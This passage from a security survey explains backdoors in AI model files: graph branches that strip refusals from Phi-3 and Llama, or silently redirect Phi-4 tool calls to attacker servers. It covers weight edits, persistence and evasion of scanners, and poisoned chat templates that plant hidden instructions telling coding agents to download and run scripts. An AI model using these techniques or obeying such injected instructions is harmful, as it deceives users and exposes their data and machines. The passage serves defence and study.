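| 1 | The prompt, which contains the trigger | Changes from 0 to 1 | "I" |
| 2 | "I" and the cache | 1 | "like" |
| 3 | "like" and the cache | 1 | "tea" |

Without the marker, `t(x)` would return to 0 on the second run, and the model would generate its own next token. The backdoor also has to record how much of the sentence it has produced, which it can do in the same place as the marker.

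HiddenLayer demonstrated this with Phi-3 mini, a small language model from Microsoft. The trigger was the word "ShadowLogic", and the forced reply was "Model has been jailbroken, will now follow all instructions". The backdoor only made the model produce that sentence and did not change its safeguards.

### Switching off a model's refusals

A year later, three of the company's researchers did disable the safeguards. In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) added operations to Phi-3 mini and to Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta. When a prompt began with the trigger phrase, these operations adjusted the model's intermediate values to suppress refusals. The formula's addition took place inside the network instead of at the output, and the model then wrote its reply as usual.

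The researchers tested both models on requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful prompts. The unmodified models complied with none of them. With the backdoor, Phi-3 complied with 62% and Llama with 70%. The backdoor added roughly 5 milliseconds to a 400-millisecond reply, or about 1.2%, which few users or monitoring systems would notice.

These results are much less reliable than the tench result. A backdoor that forces a particular output works whenever the detector fires, but one that alters intermediate values changes only what the model is likely to write, and about a third of the harmful requests still failed. The paper's results section also omits the number of prompts and the criteria for counting a reply as compliance. The researchers looked at ordinary replies and judged them unaffected, a check that could miss a small loss of quality.

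Such a backdoor is more useful against a model that someone else operates, because anyone can download Phi-3 or Llama and remove the safeguards from their own copy without needing to hide the change. A company might download the altered file, confirm that it refuses harmful requests and offer it to the public as a chatbot. A visitor who knew the phrase could then get harmful answers from it. A separate filter on the chatbot's replies could still catch these answers, because the backdoor affects only the model.

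Schulz and colleagues reported the method to the ONNX team, but there is no faulty line of code to fix, unlike in PickleScan and Keras. ONNX Runtime, the program that runs files in the ONNX format, is working correctly when it carries out a graph that contains a backdoor. The same kind of edit can serve a harmless purpose, such as strengthening a model's refusals, so finding one does not by itself prove bad intent.

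### Altered web addresses in tool calls

Many applications now let a language model use tools, for example to fetch a web page or send an email. The model writes a tool call, a short block of structured text that names the tool and its inputs, and other software carries it out. Users often see only the model's conversational reply.

In *Agentic ShadowLogic*, Divyanshu (2026) exploited this separation with a backdoor in an ONNX version of Microsoft's Phi-4. When the model was about to write a web address inside a tool call, the backdoor changed the address so that the request went to a server the attacker controlled. The server recorded the request, fetched the page the user wanted and passed it back. The model's reply then named the original address and described the correct page.

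The attacker would learn which pages the model had visited and what they contained. The server would also receive any passwords or access keys included in the web addresses. In another demonstration, the server inserted a hidden instruction into the page it returned. When the user asked which address the model had fetched, the model followed the instruction and gave the original address.

This backdoor's trigger is something the model does in normal use, not a secret phrase as in Schulz and colleagues' paper. The attacker therefore does not need access to the victim's application and can affect everyone who uses it, even though they have asked for nothing harmful.

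Divyanshu writes that the technique works on all tool-calling models that have computational graphs, but demonstrates it only on Phi-4 and gives no success rate. The altered address is visible in the tool call, so an application that displayed its tool calls would reveal the change. A network that allowed connections only to approved sites would block the request. HiddenLayer, which published the demonstration, sells a scanner that it presents as the remedy.

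### One user's trigger and another user's answer

Küchler and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, provide evidence from outside the security industry. They studied batching, in which a server processes several users' requests together to use its hardware more efficiently. Each user's answer should depend only on that user's request, but they altered the graphs of language models so that a trigger in one request could affect another in the same batch.

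Their simplest attacks copy values from one position in the batch to another. Let `a` be the attacker's request and `v` the victim's. If the attacker wants to control the victim's answer, the victim receives

`y'(v) = f(v) + t(a)(f(a) − f(v))`

When the attacker's request contains the trigger, `t(a)` is 1 and the victim receives `f(a)`, the answer to the attacker's request. A similar backdoor gives the attacker a copy of the victim's answer. The researchers did not measure a success rate for either attack, because direct copying succeeds whenever the detector recognises the trigger.

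Because copying an answer does not reveal the victim's question, the researchers adjusted the model's intermediate values so that it would repeat the question in its answer. They used similar adjustments to make a model refuse a request or threaten to report the user to a security team. The table shows the best result for each aim on three models, with the unmodified model's result in brackets.

| Aim | Gemma 2B | Qwen2-VL 2B | Apertus 8B |
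|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the user's question | 93% (8%) | 100% (6%) | 99% (5%) |
| Refuse the request | 100% (0%) | 100% (29%) | 100% (11%) |
| Threaten to report the user | 99% (2%) | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) |

The researchers tried seven positions in each network, and the results varied widely. On Gemma, the threat appeared in 3% to 99% of replies, depending on the position. Reporting the best position is reasonable because an attacker could try all seven before uploading the model. The measure of refusal is crude because it counted any reply containing the word "sorry", which the unmodified Qwen model produced 29% of the time.

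An attacker on a real service would not control whose requests shared a batch, so spying on a chosen person would be hard. Küchler and colleagues consider untargeted attacks more realistic, such as collecting strangers' data for phishing. The attack also requires a service to run the altered graph. The researchers doubt that an employee could easily get one through the code reviews at a leading AI company, and they see the main risk in models that third parties convert to another format or republish on a hub.

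Attacks that use a backdoor in a model's graph may not have happened yet. Childress, Collyer and Knapp report in *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey from the Alan Turing Institute, that a commercial scanner has flagged suspicious graphs on Hugging Face. They knew of no public analysis showing that anyone could trigger a backdoor in one of these graphs.

### Which formats can carry a graph backdoor

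An attacker can put a graph backdoor in a model file only if the file determines the graph. HiddenLayer lists ONNX, TensorFlow, Core ML (Apple's format) and OpenVINO (Intel's) among the formats that do. With other formats, separate software determines some or all of the graph.

| Format | What determines the graph | Where a graph backdoor would have to be |
|---|---|---|
| ONNX, TensorFlow, Core ML, OpenVINO | The model file | In the model file |
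| Keras | The file's configuration, which arranges layers defined in the library | In the configuration, if the permitted layers are sufficient |
| PyTorch state dict | Separate Python code | In that code |
| safetensors | Separate code, usually in a library | In that code |
| GGUF | Mostly the program that runs the model | In that program |

Many models are available in more than one format, and the versions may come from different people. Suppose a company publishes a model as safetensors, and a volunteer converts it to ONNX and adds a backdoor to the graph. The weights in the two files could still be identical. Schulz and colleagues therefore warn that a checksum covering only the weights cannot detect such a change.

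If the victim loads the safetensors version with an established library, the attacker would have to tamper with that library or persuade the victim to install a different one. If the graph comes from Python code in the model's repository, the victim usually has to turn on `trust_remote_code`. Reading that code first may not reveal the backdoor, because a reviewer might look for commands and downloads, while the code for a graph backdoor could consist entirely of plausible arithmetic.

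A backdoor in the weights of a safetensors file needs no extra operations, because the altered weights make the model's existing operations respond to a trigger. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft describe how to create one by editing fewer than ten neurons, the small units that make up a network's layers. They credit Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with discovering the central idea in February 2026.

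Researchers chose neurons that were almost inactive in normal use and changed their weights so that a trigger would make them produce a command, one token at a time. In Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model for operating a computer through text commands, they edited seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer. The model then produced the attacker's command in 98.8% of test cases with the trigger and in none of the harmless ones.

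The attack succeeded less often on the larger Qwen3.6-27B, although the paper describes that model as equally vulnerable. The success rate was 51% when the researchers used 23 examples to prepare the edit and 83.7% when they used 2,393.

In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) changed about 5,400 of Phi-2's 2.7 billion parameters (0.0002%) so that the model produced a short marker when the trigger appeared. The edit took less than six minutes. The edited model's most likely next token matched the original's on all eight ordinary prompts tested, but eight prompts are too few to rule out side effects. Tanveer also made models write text in the format of a tool call, but did not show that any software would carry out the call.

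## Whether graph backdoors survive retraining and can be detected

Developers often fine-tune a model they download, training it further on a smaller set of their own examples. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it can weaken or erase a backdoor stored in them. It doesn't add or remove operations, so a graph backdoor's extra branch stays in place. Fine-tuning could still make the branch harmless by adjusting the rest of the network to cancel its effect.

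### Why training on clean data leaves the branch alone

During training, a number called the loss measures how far the model's output is from the correct answer. The gradient shows how a slight change in each weight would change the loss, and the training program uses it to move every weight in the direction that lowers the loss.

Let `θ` stand for the trainable weights. In the formula for a simple graph backdoor, only the original model depends on them:

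`y' = f(x; θ) + t(x)c`

The detector `t(x)` consists of fixed operations and `c` is a fixed list of numbers, so the gradient of the loss `L` is

`∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂y' × ∂f/∂θ`

When the trigger is absent, `t(x)` is 0 and `y'` equals `f(x; θ)`, so the loss and both factors in the gradient are the same as the clean model's. Fine-tuning the clean and altered models on the same trigger-free data, with the same settings and random choices, would therefore change their weights identically.

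Even if `c` were trainable, its gradient would be `t(x) × ∂L/∂y'`, which is also 0 without the trigger. Weight decay, which many training programs use, could still shrink `c` because it shrinks every trainable number slightly at each step. An attacker can prevent this by storing `c` as a constant. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2026) stores its constant in a "buffer", which PyTorch saves with the model but does not train.

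The branch must also remain strong enough to change the answer. In the earlier example, the backdoor raised the "fox" score of a dog photograph to 11. If fine-tuning raised the "dog" score from 5 to 12, the answer would be "dog" again. The attacker can guard against this by adding a larger number or replacing the scores.

Replacing the scores also protects the backdoor if triggered images with correct labels get into the training data. If a backdoor adds to the scores, these images produce a high loss, and training adjusts the weights to compensate. But when a backdoor replaces the scores with fixed numbers, the output for a triggered image doesn't depend on the weights `θ`, so the gradient is 0 and the image contributes nothing to the weight update.

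A backdoor that ordinary data often activate may not survive retraining, because the network can learn to compensate for it. Fine-tuning removed nearly all the backdoors that Bober-Irizar and colleagues had found with their search algorithm within a few passes through the data. The only ones that survived had triggers that normal images cannot contain, such as negative pixel values.

### Experiments on persistence

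Bober-Irizar and colleagues tested whether backdoors survive fine-tuning. They trained models on 19,829 photographs of German traffic signs, as an attacker would, then fine-tuned them on a much smaller Belgian collection, as a victim might. The backdoor in the architecture remained, while one that BadNets had put in the weights faded slowly and one made by editing the weights by hand disappeared after a single pass through the data.

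The researchers also retrained three backdoored models from scratch, replacing all the weights with random numbers and training the networks to recognise 12 celebrities. Before retraining, each backdoor had a success rate above 90%. Afterwards, the two backdoors stored in the weights no longer worked. The architectural backdoor still cut accuracy on marked faces about eightfold, to the level of random guessing, and one network labelled every marked face as Will Smith. They trained each model 50 times, so the result did not depend on a single run. The architectural backdoor also somewhat reduced accuracy on unmarked faces.

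In August 2025, Ring and Divyanshu ran a similar comparison on a small network that detects whether a picture contains a person. They built one backdoored version by adding extra operations and another by fine-tuning on mislabelled pictures. In both, a red square in the corner of the picture triggered the output "no person". They then fine-tuned both versions on clean data.

| Model | Accuracy on normal images | Backdoor success rate |
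|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.77% | 36.16% |
| Graph backdoor | 76.77% | 100% |
| Graph backdoor after clean fine-tuning | 77.43% | 100% |
| Weight backdoor | 67.39% | 73.82% |
| Weight backdoor after clean fine-tuning | 77.32% | 35.68% |

The original model has a "success rate" of 36.16%, presumably because it sometimes misses a person anyway. Fine-tuning lowered the weight backdoor's success rate to the original model's level, so the backdoor was gone, though Ring and Divyanshu write only that the rate more than halved. The comparison with the graph backdoor is somewhat unfair, because their weight backdoor was poor and lowered accuracy by nine points. It also rests on one short training run. But the graph backdoor replaced the model's scores with fixed numbers, so the 100% result follows from the algebra and one run is enough to confirm it. The graph backdoor also survived conversion from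 PyTorch to ONNX and then to TensorRT, NVIDIA's format for fast inference.

The same result may not hold for every language model. Schulz and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors in Phi-3 and Llama survived fine-tuning, but they call survival "plausible" based on Ring and Divyanshu's experiment. The trigger detector probably would survive, because it compares token numbers that fine-tuning normally doesn't change. The backdoor's effect is less certain to survive, because the backdoor adjusts intermediate values by amounts calculated from the original weights, and the later layers may respond differently once those weights change.

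According to a survey by Childress and colleagues, Langford and colleagues found that an architectural backdoor kept a 96.2% success rate after full retraining on ImageNet, a large image collection. The survey's second-hand figures need checking, because it also credits Bober-Irizar and colleagues with an experiment that does not appear in their paper, in which removing a backdoor's branch cut its success rate from 100% to 2%.

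All these results assume that the developer keeps the attacker's graph. Copying the weights into a clean version of the architecture removes the branch without retraining.

### Searching for the trigger

A tester can run a model on many inputs and look for strange answers. If the trigger is a fixed sequence of three tokens and the model's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000³, or about 33 trillion, possible sequences. A tester trying random three-token prompts at 1,000 a second would need about 720 years for an even chance of finding the trigger.

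Longer prompts speed up the search if the detector checks every position. A prompt of 1,000 tokens contains 998 three-token sequences, which would cut the search to about nine months at the same rate. The attacker can more than undo this by adding a fourth token to the trigger, which multiplies the number of possible sequences by 32,000. The tester also has to notice the altered answer, which may look ordinary.

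Some tools, such as Neural Cleanse, use gradients to search for the smallest change to an input that reliably produces a particular wrong answer. This works best when a partial match to the trigger has a partial effect. If the backdoor's trigger detector requires an exact match, its output stays at 0 until the whole trigger is present, so the gradient can't guide the search towards it.

Ordinary testing is much better at finding triggers that occur in normal use. The backdoor in Phi-4 changed the web address whenever the model wrote one in a tool call. A tester who compared that address with the one in the request would find the backdoor on the first attempt.

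Formal verification can cover inputs that nobody has tried. A program tries to prove that no input within a small distance of a known example activates a hidden branch. Childress and colleagues report that these programs run out of time or memory, or become too imprecise, beyond about ten million weights, far fewer than even a small language model has. The proof also covers only those nearby inputs, so a proof that allows each pixel to change slightly does not rule out a trigger such as a bright red square, which changes a few pixels a lot.

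### Rules for suspicious paths

A scanner can look for the backdoor's structure without knowing the trigger. Protect AI's scanner, Guardian, flags suspect ONNX models under rule PAIT-ONNX-200. Palo Alto Networks' *Architectural Backdoors* describes the typical sign as "a parallel path from model input to model output". This path matches one of the requirements Bober-Irizar and colleagues gave for a backdoor that survives retraining, and they suggested rejecting every architecture with such a path.

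Detection is difficult because harmless networks also have paths that bypass layers. ResNet, the classifier in HiddenLayer's first demonstration, is built around these "skip connections". A useful rule therefore has to distinguish malicious bypasses from harmless ones, but Palo Alto Networks gives neither its criteria nor a false positive rate.

The best-known model that Guardian has flagged is `SoccerTwos.onnx`, a public file on Hugging Face. The scanner labelled it "suspicious" and reported an architectural backdoor. Childress and colleagues call such findings the "first confirmed examples" of backdoors inserted during export. Elsewhere they treat them as suspicious rather than confirmed, which fits the evidence better, because nobody has publicly triggered one of the flagged branches. Confirming a backdoor would require working out what activates the branch, building a matching input and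 showing that the output changes in a way that serves an attacker. Their survey cites no such demonstration for SoccerTwos, so the finding may be a false alarm.

Guardian raised about 352,000 issues across 51,700 models in six months, but that total includes every kind of unsafe or suspicious finding, so it does not settle the matter either. The survey reports only 57 suspect ONNX graphs.

An attacker can also change the branch's appearance. Suppose the graph chooses `a` normally and `b` when the trigger is present. An explicit "if" operation would do this, but so would the sum

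`(1 − t)a + tb`

which gives `a` when `t` is 0 and `b` when `t` is 1. Schulz and colleagues write that they disguised their condition as a matrix multiplication, one of the most common operations in any language model. A rule that searched only for "if" operations would miss both versions.

Palo Alto Networks advises users to inspect a flagged model in Netron, a free program that draws computational graphs, or to contact the model's creator. In a network as small as Ring and Divyanshu's, the drawing shows the added branches standing apart from a single main path, but a large model's graph is far harder to check by eye. Contacting the creator helps if someone else tampered with the model, but not if the creator is the attacker.

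### How well people spot a backdoor

Briglia and colleagues tested human review with 14 machine-learning practitioners, most of them doctoral students. Each saw a clean and a backdoored version of the Python code for two models that process images and text, Qwen3-VL and BLIP. The backdoor changed about 1% to 1.5% of each file.

The participants first had 15 minutes to choose the version they preferred, with no warning about backdoors. Eight chose the backdoored Qwen3-VL and ten the backdoored BLIP, and nobody raised a security concern. The researchers then told them that a backdoor might be present, described roughly how it would behave and gave them five more minutes. One person found the backdoor in Qwen3-VL. Nobody found the one in BLIP, and several people pointed to harmless code instead.

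The group was small and had only five minutes, so a professional audit would probably do better. But the participants had an easier task than most users, because the researchers had already picked out the relevant files.

### Detectors with measured error rates

Briglia and colleagues also built an automatic detector, one of the few for graph backdoors with published error rates. Their backdoor adds a list of numbers to the values at one layer, which disturbs how values normally change from layer to layer. The detector learns from clean inputs how similar each layer's values normally are to the next layer's, and flags inputs that depart from this pattern.

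On BLIP, it caught 1,386 of 1,500 triggered inputs (92.4%) and flagged 9.93% of harmless ones. On Qwen3-VL, it caught all 500 triggered inputs and flagged 2.6% of harmless ones. It could also estimate which word had caused an alert, and on Qwen3-VL it picked the trigger word in 499 of 500 cases.

The detector examines requests while the model is running, and a dormant backdoor produces no signal until someone uses the trigger, so the detector cannot show that a downloaded file is safe. Even the lower false positive rate would burden a busy service. If a million harmless requests and 100 triggered ones arrived each day, the detector would raise about 26,000 false alarms alongside the 100 real ones.

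The researchers acknowledge that an attacker who knew about the detector could spread the change over several layers. A backdoor that replaced only the final output would leave the intermediate values unchanged, so this detector would have nothing to measure.

Other detectors with measured error rates look for backdoors in the weights. Their false positive rates can depend heavily on the models tested. The method in *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) wrongly flagged 12 of 48 clean image classifiers. The rate was 41.7% for classifiers with ten categories and 8.3% for those with many more.

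*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports a detector that seemed free of false alarms until its developers changed the training settings and it flagged two of six clean models. After they rescaled the measurements, it flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model in that run. A detector that examines weights would find little evidence of an attack that edits only the graph, because the weights may be identical to the original's.

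Comparable figures for graph scanners are scarce, partly because researchers lack suitable test files. Childress and colleagues found that most public collections of backdoored models focus on training data and weights. They call for collections that mark exactly which operations are malicious, so researchers can measure whether a tool finds and removes all of them.

### Comparing the graph with a trusted copy

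A user with a trusted copy of the graph can use a program to list the operations in both files and show any that appear in only one. This reveals an added branch whatever its trigger, so the user doesn't need to guess what a backdoor looks like.

Users can make a quicker comparison with a hash, a short string calculated from a file's contents. With a modern cryptographic hash, any change to the contents gives a different string in practice. Schulz and colleagues write that "traditional model checksums" are ineffective against graph backdoors, but this depends on what the hash covers and who publishes it.

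| Event | Hash of the whole file | Hash of the weights alone | Hash of the graph alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone adds a branch after publication | Changes | May stay the same | Changes |
| The publisher adds the branch before publication | Matches the published hash | Matches the published hash | Matches the published hash |
| An honest volunteer exports the model again with newer software | Usually changes | May stay the same | Often changes |

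A hash of the whole file detects tampering after publication, but a hash of the weights alone can miss it unless the attacker stores new numbers among the weights. For example, Briglia and colleagues' buffer would appear as an extra entry in the state dict. No hash helps if the publisher is the attacker, because the published hash matches the backdoored file.

Schulz and colleagues propose hashing the full graph, keeping a public register of hashes for trusted models and comparing graphs automatically whenever a company deploys a model. This would work best for exact copies of well-known files. Legitimate conversions are harder to check, because software often merges or reorders operations to make a model faster, which changes the hash just as an attack would.

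Rahaman, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *(A)iSpy* that the optimised graph depends on the software version, the settings and the hardware, so there is no single correct version to register. A user can avoid part of this problem by converting the trusted original with their own software and comparing the result with the download, but they then have a trustworthy converted model and hardly need the download.

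### Backdoors that leave the graph unchanged

Even a perfect comparison of graphs would miss a backdoor outside the graph. Rahaman and colleagues wrote a malicious extension for ONNX Runtime, which can both train and run models. A developer might install such an extension to speed up training. The attacker also adds a poisoned image to a public dataset. The image contains a faint pattern that only the extension checks for.

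When the extension detects the pattern, it removes the pattern, feeds the image back into training 200 times and multiplies the image's effect on the weights by five. With a single poisoned image in the CIFAR-10 training data, the backdoor succeeded 97.2% of the time, compared with 0.3% without the extension. The finished model had the same structure as a clean one, with 49 operations and 42 stored tensors, and the same file size of 42.65 megabytes.

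This backdoor is in the weights, so the result does not show that graph inspection misses backdoors in the graph. Comparing the weights would not help much, since two training runs usually produce different weights even without tampering. The attacker also needs to run code on the training computer, which an untrusted uploader normally cannot do. The attack matters because an honest publisher could release a backdoored model without knowing it.

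A compiler can add a backdoor after a model has been inspected. Compilers turn a model's graph into machine instructions for a particular kind of processor. *ImpNet* (2022) describes a malicious compiler that inserts a trigger detector during compilation, so the program a user runs can contain a backdoor even if the ONNX file they inspected is clean. The backdoor worked every time on image and language models, with no loss of accuracy.

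The researchers then examined a compiled language model with Ghidra, a tool for analysing machine code. The backdoor had not changed the top-level map of how the program moves between its parts, but it had added about 600 lines to a 12,000-line part. The researchers concluded that finding the backdoor in the compiled model was "intractable in general", but possible for someone who already knew the precise attack. A user with a trusted compiler could recompile the clean ONNX file, so the finding applies mainly to people who receive only the compiled program or whose own compiler is malicious.

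### What the proof of undetectable backdoors assumes

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors are impossible to detect in practice. Its two main results rest on different assumptions about what the inspector can examine.

The first applies to any model but assumes the inspector can only submit inputs and read the outputs. The attacker uses a digital signature scheme, in which the holder of a secret key can sign a message and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The detector `t(x)` equals 1 only if the input contains a valid signature. Finding an input that activates the backdoor would require forging a signature, which cryptographers believe is computationally infeasible. A tester could therefore try any realistic number of inputs without finding a difference between the backdoored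 model and the original.

An inspector who has the model file has a better chance of detecting this backdoor. Bober-Irizar and colleagues describe it as an extra component in the network, and a component that checks signatures could well stand out in the graph. The inspector might still be unable to activate the backdoor, because the file does not contain the secret key.

The second result covers inspectors who can see everything, including the architecture, the weights and the training data. It applies only to certain learning methods that generate random features of the input and then learn how to combine them. The attacker follows the prescribed method on the prescribed data but secretly controls the random numbers. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no feasible test can distinguish the resulting model from one trained honestly. The proof does not apply if the victim generates the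 random numbers, nor does it apply to language models trained in the usual way.

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that, under these assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". This is true in general, because no test can catch every backdoor, but an inspector may still be able to find an extra branch in an ONNX file. The first proof assumes the inspector can't look at the file. In the second, the backdoor is hidden in the model's random features and adds no operations.

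## Programs and hidden data in files regarded as safe

Graph backdoors change a model's answers, but a model file can also contain content that affects the computer it runs on. This content might be a graph operation that writes files, an instruction in the metadata, or a program in a part of the file that no loader reads. A repository can also contain a harmful script alongside an ordinary model. None of this requires a pickle or a change to the weights, so checking only the file format will miss it.

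### Graph operations that use files and the network

TensorFlow has operations for reading data from disk, saving a program's progress and exchanging numbers with other machines. A developer can save many of these operations in a model's graph, and TensorFlow will carry them out on the computer of anyone who runs the model. TensorFlow's security policy therefore describes models as programs.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025, *My model is malware to you*) investigated what an attacker could do with these operations and named the attack TensorAbuse. They found 1,083 "persistent" functions in TensorFlow 2.15.0, meaning functions that TensorFlow saves as part of a model. A language model helped them sort these by capability, such as file access or network messaging.

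The researchers built four test attacks from 20 of these functions. One leaked a file, one revealed the victim's internet address, one ran arbitrary code and one gave the attacker a command line on the victim's computer. ModelScan and the scanners on Hugging Face and TensorFlow Hub detected none of them. The tests prove that this gap exists, but they can't be used to estimate how often attackers use it.

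*Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* (Nabeel and Starov, 2025) offers an explanation for the scanners' failure. Scanners look for the names of operations meant to read files, write files or use the network, but some TensorFlow operations meant for other purposes, such as printing and debugging, can do the same things. Graph operations therefore pose the same gadget problem as Python functions.

The two Palo Alto Networks researchers demonstrated the attack with a toy model that multiplies its input by five. If the input is 6, the model correctly returns 30, but it also reads a private file and sends the contents to the attacker. In the notation used for graph backdoors, `y' = f(x)` for every input, with or without a trigger, so comparing the model's answers with those of a clean copy would not reveal the attack.

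They also built a version that downloaded a malicious program and wrote it to disk. They had no operation that could start the program directly, so the attack relied on the computer running the file later.

TensorAbuse takes effect during inference, the stage at which a model makes predictions, so a dynamic scanner that only loads the file would have nothing to record. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that also monitors the computer during inference. In tests, the tool caught all four attacks.

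### What a chat template does

A chat application stores a conversation as a list of messages, each labelled with its source. Messages come from the user and the model, and there may also be a system message containing standing instructions from the application's developer. The model receives all of this as one continuous piece of text. A small program called the chat template joins the messages together and adds markers to show where each one begins and where the model's reply should start.

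Developers train different models with different markers, so publishers supply a template with each model. GGUF files store the template in their metadata. Models in safetensors or PyTorch format usually come with one in a separate text file in the repository.

Templates need some logic to do this job. For example, one might add a default system message if the application has not supplied its own. An attacker can use the same kind of condition to add something else:

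`if the user's message contains "kettle", add the instruction "recommend Acme"`

The user sees their own question and a reply that recommends Acme kettles. The added instruction never appears in the chat window.

A chat template turns a conversation into the text that the model reads. A poisoned template changes that text when a trigger is present, which changes the model's reply. The weights are unchanged, so their hash would still match the original publisher's. When the trigger is absent, the poisoned template produces the same text as the clean one, and the model behaves normally.

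A poisoned template is less reliable than a graph backdoor that replaces the output, because the template only adds text to the prompt, which the model may not follow.

In July 2025, the security company Pillar Security showed that an attacker could change the template in a legitimate GGUF file and re-upload it. It also found that a repository's web page could display a clean template while the downloaded file contained a poisoned one, so anyone checking a template has to read it from the file itself. Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe later tested the attack on 18 models from seven families, using four programs that run them.

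According to Promptfoo, poisoned models pass the standard scans on platforms such as Hugging Face because the template is valid Jinja2 and contains no malware. An older template attack, which is easier to recognise, tries to break out of the template engine and run commands on the computer. Many engines now prevent this. A poisoned template doesn't need to break out, because templates are designed to add text to prompts.

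### Bytes after the last tensor

A GGUF file begins with a header, the metadata and a table of tensor positions, followed by the weights. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, explains that programs such as llama.cpp and LM Studio read only the parts of the file that the header points to. They ignore anything after the last tensor and give no warning.

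Suppose the weights begin at byte 1,000 of a file, and the last tensor starts 400 bytes after that and is 100 bytes long. The model then ends at byte 1,500. If the whole file is 1,800 bytes, it contains 300 bytes that no loader will read. In a real model of several gigabytes, the unread space at the end could hold a complete program without making the file noticeably larger.

Safetensors does not have this weakness, because its loader rejects a file with extra bytes at the end. But it can't prevent someone from hiding data in the weights themselves. Düzgün traces that idea to EvilModel, a 2021 study that stored malware in the least significant bits of a model's weights, where changes barely affect its performance.

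In either case, the hidden bytes do nothing until another program extracts and runs them, so the attacker needs a way to make that happen.

### The two campaigns that Malspark found

Düzgün's article appeared on the site of Malspark, a security project, on 27 November 2026. It reports on a scan, run the day before, of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that 226,310 of them had GGUF files. The scan found five malicious models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads in total.

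| | Mir2k | timdedid |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious models | Two | Three identical copies of one small model |
| Hidden content | A Windows trojan after the last tensor and, later, a poisoned template | A poisoned template |
| When the template adds its instruction | Before every reply | When the user's message contains a common phrase such as "What is" |
| What the instruction asks for | A reply that opens with a line of commands | An agent that downloads and runs a script |
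| Who still had to act | A user, by running the line | An agent with access to a command line, by obeying |
| Downloads by 27 November | 1,946 | 482 |

All five models were advertised as "uncensored" or as versions with refusals removed. Such models rarely come from the original developer, so people who want one are used to downloading from strangers.

ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that Mir2k, a new account, created 14 repositories on 22 November. Twelve were empty and were named after models that people expected companies to release soon. The other two later contained the trojan, which can steal browser passwords, record keystrokes, take pictures with the webcam and mine cryptocurrency when the computer is idle.

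One of the two files had about half a megabyte of filler after the trojan, so a scanner that examined only the last few kilobytes would miss it. In the other file, the attacker compressed the trojan, which removed the patterns antivirus programs look for. Faisal writes that neither antivirus engines nor pickle scanners flagged the files in Düzgün's tests.

Mir2k uploaded both models with clean templates, on 22 and 24 November. On 26 November the account replaced the templates, and the models then began each reply with a line of Windows commands. A user who ran the line would extract the trojan from the model file and start it. Loading a model or chatting with it would not start the trojan unless the user also ran the line. But many people copy commands from chatbots, and these commands came from models that otherwise worked properly.

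The delay also meant that inspecting the templates before 26 November would have revealed nothing wrong. But the trojan was in the files from the start, so a check for extra bytes could have caught both models on the day they were uploaded.

The timdedid models targeted coding agents, programs that let a language model run commands on a computer. The trigger was common enough to appear in a user's first question. When it appeared, the template added a false system instruction to download a script and run it out of sight. The attack could succeed without any decision by the user if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run commands. Düzgün could not recover the script, so nobody has publicly established what it did.

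### Downloads, infections and the number of malicious models

The title of Düzgün's article refers to more than 2,400 victims, but Düzgün acknowledges in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), a German news report, makes the same point and adds that nobody knows how many computers were infected.

The number is probably far below 2,428. Copies of the Mir2k models from before 26 November contain the trojan without the template that activates it, and the published figures don't separate earlier downloads from later ones. The trojan also runs only on Windows, and only if the user ran the line. The timdedid models were a risk only to people who had connected them to an agent with access to a command line.

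Five is also a minimum for the number of malicious models, because the scan used one new tool to look for poisoned templates and hidden bytes in GGUF files, and a tool finds only what its rules describe. *Canary*, an undated audit of about 185,000 GGUF models, lists 24 malicious templates, or about one per 7,700 models. Düzgün's scan found one per 45,000 GGUF repositories. The gap doesn't prove that either audit is wrong, since they may have used different definitions and covered different periods, but it shows that a single tool's count is a poor estimate of the total.

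A scan of one hub also misses copies elsewhere. According to Faisal, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 28 November, when the download count had reached 2,807. The next day, KIberblick found a timdedid model still available from Ollama, another service for downloading models, with 173 downloads. Its hash matched the malicious file's. Disabling a repository also doesn't remove copies people have already downloaded.

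### Scripts in the same repository

A model repository can hold any kind of file, and some attackers have simply added a script instead of exploiting the model format. In May 2026, HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* described an imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. The uploader had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and included a Python script that downloaded password-stealing malware on Windows. The attack worked only if the user ran the script or a second file that started it.

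The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending models. The Hacker News (2026) reported that it received about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours, and that these numbers were suspected of being inflated. If so, the inflated numbers were part of the deception, because users tend to take popularity as a sign that a model is safe.

Other attackers rely on `trust_remote_code`, the setting through which a user agrees to run Python code from a model's repository. The security company Pluto Security disclosed a way around that setting in June 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026). In October, Pluto Security reported a campaign that needed no flaw because the victims had turned the setting on.

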